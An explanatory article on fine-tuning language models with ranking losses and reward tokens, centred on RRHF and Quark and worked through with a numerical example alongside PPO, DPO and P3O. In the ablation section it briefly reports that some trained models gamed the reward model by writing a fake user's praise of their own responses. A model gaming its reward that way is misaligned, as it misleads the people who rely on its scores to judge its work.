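# Fine-tuning language models on feedback with ranking losses and reward tokens: RRHF and Quark compared

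## What problem do ranking losses and reward tokens solve?

RRHF and Quark are methods for fine-tuning a language model on scored text. A pretrained language model continues text in the style of its training data, which includes plenty of rude, false and repetitive writing. Developers fine-tune the model, or train it further, to change this. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) puts a reward token in front of each training text, which is a special token in the model's input that indicates how well the text scored. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses a ranking loss, which penalises the model when it gives a worse response a higher score than a better one. Both groups wanted the benefits of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, with far fewer components.

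### How a language model scores a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) start from this product and treat the model as a policy. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term that here means the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

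Products of many small numbers shrink quickly, so in practice people add up logarithms. For a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the product is 0.04 and its natural logarithm is about −3.22. Longer responses have more negative terms, so their totals tend to be lower, whatever their quality. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for this and gives the length-normalised log-probability, here about −1.07.

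Suppose a model has produced four responses to one prompt, and a scorer has given each a reward. The numbers are invented.

| Response | Reward | Length-normalised log-probability | Typical probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −1.2 | 0.30 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.22 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.37 |

The rewards rank the responses A, B, C, D, but the model's own scores rank them B, D, A, C, so the worst response, D, outranks the best, A. The small gap between D's score of −1.0 and A's score of −1.2 adds up over every token. If both responses are 20 tokens long, the model is about 55 times more likely to produce D.

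### What imitation leaves out

The simplest repair is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to raise the probability of given example responses. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the example, summed over tokens:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

SFT takes little compute and works well enough that nearly every later method starts from an SFT model. But its loss can only train the model to produce a given response. In the example, a developer can train on A but can only leave D out. Raising A's probability lowers the combined probability of the other responses, since the total must stay at one, but the loss doesn't target D. B may fall instead, and D may even rise if it shares phrases with A. Training on all four responses would be worse, because the loss would then raise D along with A.

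Flipping the sign of the loss for D would train the model to lower D's log-probability, which has no lower bound. The optimiser could keep reducing the loss indefinitely by pushing that log-probability down, possibly ruining the model's fluency. Training on negative examples therefore needs some comparison or limit.

Training a model to imitate examples has problems even when the examples are good. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) objective does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing a different synonym. It also trains the model to put probability on every human demonstration, including the poor ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes SFT and RLHF as differing in scale, since SFT updates the model token by token towards a specific text, while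 RLHF works on whole responses and can include negative feedback.

Lu and colleagues started with the problem of models producing unwanted text, such as insults. They argue that it is hard to collect a corpus that captures "non-toxic" writing, and that a model may overfit to it and lose other abilities. A detector of toxic text is easier to obtain, but it scores finished text and gives no token-by-token feedback. Developers also cannot differentiate through it to find out how to change the model's parameters, so they need another way to turn a score for a whole text into a training signal.

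### The classic pipeline

RLHF does this in stages, starting with human comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players by showing people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asking which was better. In some domains people found this easier than giving scores. Ziegler and colleagues found that people also struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores for text, so they asked labelers to pick the best of four continuations.

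The version that became standard is InstructGPT, introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The OpenAI team first ran SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 other prompts. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is respectable for a matter of taste but leaves a lot of noise in the signal.

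People cannot rate every sample that a training run generates, so the next stage fits a reward model, a model that gives a response a score meant to predict human preference. In InstructGPT this was a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

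$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If the rewards in the example came from such a model, a person would choose A over B with probability $\sigma(1.0)$, about 73%, and A over D with probability $\sigma(3.0)$, about 95%.

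Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the response the labeler preferred and $r_l$ is the score of the other. Response D scores −1.0, which is 3 points below A. If the labeler chose A over D, the loss is about 0.05. If the labeler chose D, the loss is about 3.05, and the update pulls the two scores sharply towards each other. Only differences enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary and D's score is meaningful only relative to other scores. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

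The last stage trains the policy against the reward model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy generates a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. Another network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward the response will earn. The advantage is the actual reward minus this estimate, and its sign determines whether the update makes the tokens more or less likely. If the value model estimates 0.6 for the example prompt, then, ignoring the penalty described next, A has an advantage of +1.4 and D has one of −1.6. The update makes A's tokens more likely and D's less likely, so the policy now learns from the bad response too.

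PPO also limits the size of each step. It tracks the ratio between a token's new probability and its old one, and once the ratio has moved past a set bound in the intended direction, that token stops contributing to the update. Yuan and colleagues set the bound at 20% in their PPO baseline. The updated policy then generates new samples and the cycle repeats. This makes PPO an online method, whereas offline methods train on samples fixed beforehand.

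The missing piece is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the trained model's output distribution away from a reference model's. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model, and the reward becomes

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has raised A's total log-probability from −30, its value under the reference model, to −20. The penalty is then 1.0, and A's reward of 2.0 drops to 1.0. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the logarithm in the formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another.

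Without such a penalty, a policy can drift into text that scores well but reads badly. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model to maximise a sentiment classifier's score and relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent. Stiennon and colleagues used it both to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs and to keep its outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Reward models are imperfect stand-ins for human judgement, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) showed that optimising too hard against one eventually harms the true objective, a problem called over-optimisation.

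The KL penalty is popular, but how much it helps is less clear. In that paper's reinforcement learning runs, the penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance from the starting model, but brought no measurable gain on the "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. The penalty may work mainly by stopping the policy from moving too far from the starting model. That distance is still worth controlling. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) found that performance grows roughly with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. Past a certain point, a larger KL budget does not improve performance without more comparisons.

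### Why people wanted something simpler

PPO in this form keeps four models in memory:

- the policy, which generates responses and learns;
- the value model, which predicts reward and also learns;
- the reward model, which scores responses and stays frozen;
- the reference model, which supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty and stays frozen too.

Stiennon and colleagues used a policy, value model and reward model of equal size. Their largest policy had 6.7 billion parameters, so with the reference model, training used nearly 27 billion parameters to produce one 6.7-billion-parameter model. They gave the policy and value model separate parameters, which kept early value updates from damaging the pretrained policy. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of only 6 billion parameters, even with a 175-billion-parameter policy, because this saved computation and because they had found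 that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

Besides PPO's memory use, Yuan and colleagues object to its many tunable settings, which cover the size of updates, the design of the reward and the estimation of advantages. Lu and colleagues stress that deep reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to variance in the reward, and that the usual remedies are specialised heuristics and additional models, which often double the number of parameters to train.

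According to the web edition of Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, many companies thought in 2023 that they could skip RLHF, and the phrase "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was popular. Doubts about RLHF lasted longest among open groups, which could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. The evidence went against this view, and these groups needed a cheaper way to learn from preferences. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, became the best-known option.

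Memory is a weaker reason to avoid reinforcement learning today than it was when RRHF and Quark appeared. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that the Chinese lab DeepSeek uses, drops the value model, which by Lambert's count saves one full set of model weights. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. In the example, the average is 0.625, so A gets +1.375 and D gets −1.625 before a rescaling step.

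### Best-of-n, and the two shortcuts

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without further training the policy. It samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. From the four responses in the example, it returns A, even though the policy ranks A third.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, tried this on a version of GPT-3 that searches the web before it answers. They had collected about 6,000 human demonstrations, but expected that imitation alone was unlikely to take the model far beyond human performance. Human judges preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. They preferred a PPO-trained model's answer to the imitation-trained model's only 58% of the time. The gap may not carry over to ordinary chat, since 64 attempts at browsing let the system visit many more websites and judge the findings with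 hindsight. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues also suspect that their reward model was more robust under best-of-n than under PPO, because its training data came mainly from the imitation model and from best-of-n samples.

Best-of-64 sampling generates and scores 64 answers to every question at generation time and keeps only one. It never updates the policy's parameters, so it must repeat this work for each new question. PPO takes a lot of compute during training, but afterwards the model answers with a single sample.

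RRHF and Quark both aim to produce that single sample without the components PPO needs. RRHF trains the model to give higher-reward candidate responses higher probability, using a loss summed over pairs of responses. Quark labels each sampled text with a token for its reward level, trains on all the labeled texts, and gives the model the token for the highest level at generation time.

Both methods therefore use D. RRHF trains the model to rank it below A, B and C, while Quark uses it as an example of what a low reward token means.

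Both methods still need a scorer. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) classes RRHF as a "reward-free" method, which is a little misleading. The loss can run on human rankings alone, but in their main experiments Yuan and colleagues ranked responses with a reward model trained on human preferences. Quark's original rewards for training samples came from automatic classifiers and metrics, including Google's Perspective API for toxicity, rather than from human raters.

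## How does RRHF train a model to rank its own answers?

RRHF scores candidate responses before training begins. For each prompt $x$, Yuan and colleagues collect $k$ responses and give each response $y_i$ a reward $r_i$. The responses can come from the model itself, from other models or from people. The training run then only has to load the policy, and the code adds about 30 lines to a standard SFT script.

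The main RRHF experiments used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a collection of dialogues in which people chose the better of two responses. The policy was usually Alpaca 7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. Alpaca generated four responses to each prompt, the dataset supplied two more, and a reward model trained on the same dataset scored all six. Sampling took four to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, and training took about as long.

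RRHF also works with other sources of responses and rewards. To train a chatbot called Wombat, Yuan and colleagues took two responses per prompt from ChatGPT and one each from an older OpenAI model, LLaMA and Alpaca. ChatGPT also rated each response from 1 to 5 on relevance, correctness, coherence and safety, and the sum of these ratings became the reward. On a test of 80 questions, Wombat scored 612 points, against 574 for an Alpaca model trained only to imitate ChatGPT's responses.

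### The ranking loss

During training, the policy's score for a candidate is its length-normalised log-probability:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

The ranking loss compares these scores with the rewards, one pair at a time:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

In each pair, $y_j$ is the response with the higher reward. The pair adds nothing to the loss if the policy also gives $y_j$ the higher score; otherwise, it adds the gap between the two scores. RRHF ranks a whole set of candidates by summing these terms over all pairs, and the six candidates in the main experiments make fifteen pairs.

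The four invented responses from the previous section had rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and the policy's scores for them were −1.2, −0.9, −1.5 and −1.0. Here are their six pairs:

| Better response | Worse response | Worse score minus better score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A | C | −0.3 | 0 |
| A | D | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | C | −0.6 | 0 |
| B | D | −0.1 | 0 |
| C | D | 0.5 | 0.5 |

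The total is 1.0. Training adjusts the scores using the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each score changes. Every violated pair adds +1 to the worse response's gradient and −1 to the better one's. A is the better response in two violated pairs, so its gradient is −2. B gets +1, C gets −1 and D gets +2. Training moves scores against the gradient, so it raises A and C and lowers B and D, with A and D moving twice as fast as B and C.

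Suppose the four scores could move independently, and each step moved a score by 0.05 times its gradient. The policy would reach the right order in five steps:

| Step | A | B | C | D | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.20 | −0.90 | −1.50 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −1.10 | −0.95 | −1.45 | −1.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −1.00 | −1.05 | −1.35 | −1.20 | 0.15 |
| 5 | −1.00 | −1.05 | −1.25 | −1.30 | 0 |

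If all the responses are 20 tokens long, D started out about 55 times more likely than A, and A is now about 400 times more likely than D. B, a decent response, lost some probability because the policy had ranked it above A. After step 5 every pair is in order, so the ranking gradient is zero and the ranking loss has no further effect on these responses, even though A leads B by only 0.05 in log-probability per token.

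### Why the score is an average

Using an average rather than a sum matters because sums favour short responses. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) explain the problem in their paper on SimPO, a later method that uses the same score without a reference model. If the better response is longer, a loss on sums forces the model to inflate the probability of long text until that response's score catches up. When they removed length normalisation from SimPO, the model's responses became longer and worse.

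Averaging also has a drawback, because a model doesn't sample responses according to their average log-probability. If A were 40 tokens long with a score of −1.0 and D were 10 tokens long with a score of −1.3, RRHF would count the pair as correctly ordered. But A's total log-probability would be −40 and D's −13, so the model would still be far more likely to produce D. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, point out that there is no clear way to sample from the length-normalised likelihood. Meng and colleagues reply, in effect, that the average is at least close to what guides generation in beam search, a procedure that keeps several likely continuations at each step and compares them. The length-normalised score has remained in use, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) still presents SimPO, which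 uses it, as the variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

### Only the order of the rewards counts

The rewards appear in $L_{\text{rank}}$ only under the summation sign, where they decide which response in each pair is better. If the four rewards were 100, 3, 2.9 and 2.8, the loss and its gradient would be the same. Yuan and colleagues chose this design because they consider comparisons easier to learn than absolute values. It also means that a reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect the loss.

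The drawback is that RRHF gives a pair of answers with nearly equal reward scores the same weight as a pair with very different scores. The reward model in the paper's main experiments matched the human choice on only 68.49% of test pairs, and presumably many of its mistakes were on pairs it scored almost equally.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, tried to fix this by multiplying each pair's loss by the difference in reward, raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 1, the weights in the example are 1.0 for A against B, 3.0 for A against D and 1.5 for C against D. The gradient on D rises from 2 to 4.5 while the gradient on B stays at 1, so the update penalizes D, which has the lowest reward, much more than B.

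They trained Alpaca 7B on the same six candidates per prompt that Yuan and colleagues had used, with and without the weights. Three language models judged 300 pairs of responses by majority vote. The weighted version won 79.0% of the comparisons and plain RRHF won 16.3%. The margin was much narrower on a summarisation dataset, where the starting model was LLaMA 2 7B, at 47.7% to 38.0%.

With beam search, weighting at a power of 0.5 raised the mean score from −0.833 to −0.765 on the reward model used in training. A second reward model, not used in RRHF's training, also scored the weighted version higher, so the size of a reward difference evidently carries useful information that plain RRHF discards. But the second model scored both versions below the original Alpaca, so how much either version improved on its starting point depends on which reward model is used.

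### Where the loss came from

Yuan and colleagues adapted the loss from *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a method for training models to summarise articles in new words. Summarisation models normally learn by imitating one reference summary per article. Liu and colleagues noticed that this gives a model no practice at comparing two imperfect summaries. They had BART, a standard summarisation model, generate candidate summaries of news articles, then took the best and the worst by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference summary. BART gave the better one a higher probability only 54.80% of the time, compared with 79.63% after BRIO training.

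BRIO's loss has the same form as RRHF's, plus a margin:

$$L_{\text{ctr}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j>i} \max\big(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big)$$

Here the summaries $S_1, S_2, \dots$ run from best to worst, and $f$ is a log-probability divided by a power of the length. The margin requires a better summary to score at least $\lambda$ higher for each place it ranks above the other. In the four-response example, B scores 0.1 higher than D and ranks two places above it. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the required lead is 0.2, so the pair would still add 0.1 to the loss.

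Yuan and colleagues dropped the margin because they got good results without it and tuning $\lambda$ takes time, but it may still have helped. Without a margin, the loss is zero even when two responses have identical scores, so a policy can reach zero loss without clearly preferring the better response. Meng and colleagues found that increasing the margin improved the quality of their model's responses up to a point and then harmed it, though their loss differs from RRHF's in other ways.

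BRIO gives an example of what a model can learn from bad candidates. Some reference summaries in the news dataset contained the phrase "click here", left over from a web link. BART, trained by imitation, reproduced the phrase in 96 of its test summaries, while the BRIO model never did. Liu and colleagues think that candidates with the phrase rarely earned a high ROUGE score, so training lowered their probability.

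The loss doesn't depend on any particular scorer. Liu and colleagues also ranked candidates with BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, and the resulting model improved on both ROUGE and BERTScore. *BRIDO* (2025) keeps the loss but ranks each summary by its similarity to the other candidates, to reduce made-up content. RRHF similarly replaced ROUGE with a reward model.

### What the cross-entropy term adds

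RRHF has a second term, an ordinary SFT loss (also called cross-entropy) on the candidate with the highest reward:

$$L_{\text{ft}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_{\text{best},t} \mid x, y_{\text{best},<t}), \qquad L = L_{\text{rank}} + L_{\text{ft}}$$

RRHF applies this term to the highest-scoring candidate, which may well be the model's own, whereas BRIO applies it to the human-written reference summary. With only one candidate, there are no pairs to compare, so RRHF reduces to SFT.

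Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on their ranking loss alone, without the cross-entropy term, could still pick good summaries from a list but could no longer write them. The ranking loss depends only on the average log-probability of the tokens in each text, so the model can reduce it in ways that ruin its writing. To lower the score of a 20-token response by 0.5, for instance, the model can cut the log-probability of a single token by 10. That token might be a common word that many good responses contain. The cross-entropy term applies to every token of a good response, which keeps the probabilities balanced along the text.

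The term also fixes the level of the scores. The ranking loss depends only on the differences between scores, so it stays the same if all four drop by 3. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) showed that such shifts happen in practice with losses of this family. The probabilities of preferred and rejected responses rose together in some training runs and fell together in others, even as the gap between them grew.

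The reason is that responses share parameters, so their scores can't really move independently as they did in the table above. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the better and the worse response's scores with respect to the model's parameters. A small training step of size $\eta$ on one violated pair changes the scores by roughly

$$\Delta p_w \approx \eta\,(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l), \qquad \Delta p_l \approx \eta\,(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2)$$

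Suppose $\|g_w\|^2$ is 4, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 9 and $g_w \cdot g_l$ is 5. Then the better response's score falls by $\eta$ and the worse one's falls by $4\eta$. The gap grows by $3\eta$, as intended, but the better response also becomes less likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues derived this for DPO and extended it to other losses based on a difference. They also showed that $g_w \cdot g_l$ tends to be larger when the two responses share more tokens. Four responses from one model to the same prompt are likely to share many tokens, so RRHF is probably prone to this problem. The cross-entropy term counteracts it by directly raising the best response's likelihood.

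How strong is that push? The two terms have equal weights on paper, but $L_{\text{ft}}$ is a sum over tokens and $L_{\text{rank}}$ is built from averages. If A is 20 tokens long, its $L_{\text{ft}}$ is 20 × 1.2 = 24, next to a ranking loss of 1.0. Raising A's average score by a small amount reduces $L_{\text{ft}}$ by 20 times that amount, so the full gradients are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
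| From the ranking loss | −2 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| From the cross-entropy | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −22 | +1 | −1 | +2 |

For a response of 100 tokens, the cross-entropy contributes −100, while the ranking loss can contribute at most −5 with six candidates. As the formula is written, RRHF therefore mostly imitates the best candidate, with a fairly gentle correction to the order of the rest. This balance depends on the implementation. Many training libraries average the cross-entropy over tokens by default, which would cut its contribution in the example from −20 to −1 and make the ranking loss dominant.

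Experiments have given conflicting results on how to weight the ranking loss against the cross-entropy. In BRIO, where the cross-entropy is also a sum, ROUGE improved as the weight on the ranking loss rose from 0.1 to 100, then fell at 1,000. Yuan and colleagues got worse results with weights of 10 and 100 than with equal weights, but they call these experiments preliminary and give no figures. When Meng and colleagues wrote out RRHF's loss for their own comparison, they put an adjustable weight on the cross-entropy, which seems the safer choice.

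### What the ablations found

Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF's components by removing them one at a time and measuring the mean reward of the trained model's responses. Alpaca scored −1.18 before this training. Training on only the best candidate, without the ranking loss, raised the score to −1.14, while training with the full RRHF loss raised it to −1.03. The ranking loss therefore accounts for 0.11 of the total gain of 0.15.

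That share is surprisingly large for a term with such a small nominal weight. A plausible explanation is that the model had little left to learn from imitation. Most of the candidates came from Alpaca's own beam search, which looks for responses to which Alpaca already assigns high probability, so raising the best one's probability changes the model only slightly. The ranking loss supplies new information about which of the model's likely responses are worse.

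The effect is small in absolute terms. If the reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.11 means a person would prefer the higher-scoring response about 53% of the time. The effect is probably real, though, because three runs of a very similar set-up scored −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05, which differ by at most 0.04.

The choice of candidates made a bigger difference. When Yuan and colleagues trained Alpaca on only the dataset's two responses, its score fell from −1.18 to −1.31. They trained two other models the same way: the original LLaMA, which started at −1.89, and a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on the dataset's preferred responses, which started at −1.46. All three ended at the same score because they had learned from the same candidates.

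Alpaca did better with its own four responses, reaching −1.08, and better still with all six candidates. Replacing beam search with random sampling from the model's distribution gave −0.96, the best result from a single round.

Yuan and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure, which improved the results slightly. After the first round, which they call IP-1, the newly trained model wrote four responses to each prompt, and these replaced Alpaca's in the next round. The mean reward rose from −1.02 in IP-1 to −0.96 in IP-2 and −0.94 in IP-3. Human judges compared 100 pairs of responses from the first two rounds, calling 90 ties and preferring the second round's model in the other 10. Liu and colleagues had also seen a small gain from a second round with BRIO, which raised their main ROUGE score from 47.78 to 48.01. Drawing new samples continuously during training, rather than between rounds,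 has its own risks.

### Learning from the best of n

These results follow a pattern. The trained model's mean reward comes out close to the mean reward of the best candidate for each prompt:

| Candidates for Alpaca | Mean of all candidates | Mean of the best per prompt | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's two responses | −1.50 | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Alpaca's own four | −1.21 | −1.02 | −1.08 |
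| All six (IP-1) | −1.30 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| All six, second round (IP-2) | −1.13 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| All six, third round (IP-3) | −1.05 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that RRHF learns from best-of-n sampling. Picking the best of four Alpaca responses at generation time gave a mean reward of −0.97, and RRHF came within 0.06 of that while generating only one response.

Yuan and colleagues report that the trained model's performance tracks the quality of both the average candidate and the best one, but the best seems to matter more. Adding the dataset's two responses to Alpaca's own four lowered the average score from −1.21 to −1.30, because most of the added responses were worse. But a few were better than all of Alpaca's own, so the average score of the best candidates rose, and the trained model improved too. The pattern is even clearer with LLaMA, whose candidates averaged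 −2.18 with its own responses included and −1.50 with the dataset's responses alone. The best candidates averaged −1.27 and −1.28, respectively, and the trained models scored −1.34 and −1.31, so poor candidates do little harm as long as each prompt also has a good one.

Yuan and colleagues' equation for this idea doesn't quite match it. The equation sets the policy's expected reward equal to $\max_i \mathbb{E}[R(x, y_i)]$, the average reward of the best source of candidates. The quantity in their results is $\mathbb{E}[\max_i R(x, y_i)]$, the average over prompts of the best candidate's reward. Suppose one source scores 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, and another source does the reverse. Each source averages 0.5, but the best candidate for each prompt averages 1. Only the second formula explains how a policy could outperform every source it learned from.

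The trained model also fell further behind the best candidates each round, trailing their reward by 0.07 after the first, 0.19 after the second and 0.29 after the third. Part of this gap comes from how it was measured. Some models learned to continue the dialogue and write a fake user's praise for their own response, which raised the reward model's scores. Yuan and colleagues cut off these additions when they tested a model but left them in the training candidates, so the later candidates' rewards may be inflated. They say the trained model's reward stays close to the best candidates' if they leave the test responses uncut as well.

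### The policy as a reward model

Since RRHF trains a model's scores to follow the order of the rewards, those scores should work as a rough reward model. Yuan and colleagues tested this on pairs of responses that people had judged, counting how often the model gave the preferred response the higher length-normalised log-probability. Alpaca's accuracy was 45.13% before RRHF training, below the 50% expected from guessing, and 61.75% after it. An Alpaca model trained with PPO scored 46.03%, so a model can learn to write higher-scoring responses without learning to rank responses written by others.

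The policy can realistically score at most about 68%, because it learned its rankings from the reward model, which scores 68.49%. RRHF closed roughly 70% of the gap between Alpaca's starting score and that figure.

An accuracy of 61.75% is fairly high for the field. Chen and colleagues measured the same kind of accuracy in well-known models trained with RLHF or DPO and mostly found values below 60%. On one dataset, four such models scored 53% or 54% with length normalisation. The datasets differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but differences between the losses may explain the gap. DPO measures each response's probability relative to a reference model, so its loss can fall a long way while the policy still ranks a pair wrongly. In one of Chen and colleagues' DPO runs, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs when validation loss was lowest. RRHF's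 loss has no reference model, and a misranked pair keeps adding to the loss until the policy's own scores are in the right order.

A model that ranks responses well doesn't necessarily write good ones. Chen and colleagues followed a 2.8-billion-parameter model through DPO training and compared its ranking accuracy with how often a GPT-4 judge preferred its responses. Both rose at first, but once the model had moved far from its starting point, its ranking accuracy kept improving while the judge preferred its responses less often.

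## How does ranking several answers differ from learning from pairs?

RRHF learns from a list of candidate responses, but its ranking loss breaks the list into pairs. Researchers therefore often call it a pairwise method, a label they also use for algorithms that work quite differently. Other methods compute the loss over the whole ranking at once, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 test whether that helps.

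### What "pairwise" can mean

In the classic pipeline, developers use pairs only to fit the reward model. PPO then trains the policy on single responses, each with its own score.

DPO trains the policy on the pairs themselves. It starts from a known solution to the KL-penalised objective. The policy that earns the most reward after the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

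where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any policy therefore implies a reward for every response, a link that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes as a mapping between policies and reward functions. $Z(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. Putting what remains into the usual reward model loss gives DPO's loss, with $y_w$ as the preferred response and $y_l$ as the rejected one:

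$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

In the running example, response A is the best and D the worst. If both are 20 tokens long, their total log-probabilities start at −24 and −20. The starting model is also the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training moves A to −20 and D to −26, as RRHF's five steps did. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled log-ratios become 0.4 and −0.6, and the loss falls to 0.31.

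A pairwise policy gradient is a form of reinforcement learning. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, propose one called P3O, which keeps the reward model. The policy generates two new responses to a prompt, and P3O updates it in the direction

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_1 - r_2)\,\nabla\big[\log \pi(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi(y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

If the two samples are A and D, their rewards differ by 3.0, so the update makes A more likely and D less likely, with a weight of 1.5. The weight for B and C is only 0.25. P3O also limits the size of each update, as PPO does.

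P3O fixes a mismatch between PPO and its reward model. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, but it disrupts PPO. If the value model still estimates 0.6, D's advantage jumps from −1.6 to +8.4, and PPO's updates make this bad response more likely until the value model adjusts to the higher rewards. P3O needs no value model and uses only the difference between two rewards, so the shift has no effect. Wu, Zhu and colleagues report that P3O earned more reward than PPO or DPO for the same KL divergence from the starting model.

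RRHF resembles DPO in putting pairs into the policy's own loss, but it uses all $k(k-1)/2$ pairs among $k$ candidates.

| Method | Where the pairs enter | What the policy trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model and PPO | Fitting the reward model | Single new samples with scores |
| DPO | The policy's loss | Fixed pairs, usually one per prompt |
| P3O | The policy's update | Two new samples and their reward difference |
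| RRHF | The policy's loss | All pairs among $k$ scored candidates |

Computation grows with the number of candidates rather than the number of pairs, because the policy processes each candidate once and the loss reuses its score in every pair. Six candidates form fifteen pairs but take about three times as much computation as two candidates.

### The probability of a whole ranking

A listwise loss treats the ranking as a single event and asks how probable it is under the model's scores. The standard formula is the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeated choice. It picks a winner from all the candidates, then a runner-up from the rest, and so on. At each stage, a response's chance is proportional to $e^{s}$, where $s$ is its score:

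$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k-1} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{s_j}}$$

With two candidates this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability.

The running example has rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 for A, B, C and D, and length-normalised log-probabilities of −1.2, −0.9, −1.5 and −1.0. If we use the log-probabilities as scores, A ranks first with probability 0.232, B ranks ahead of both C and D with probability 0.408, and C ranks ahead of D with probability 0.378. The correct order therefore has a probability of 0.232 × 0.408 × 0.378 = 0.036, and the loss is 3.33. The policy does slightly worse than random guessing, which would give each of the 24 possible orders a probability of 0.042.

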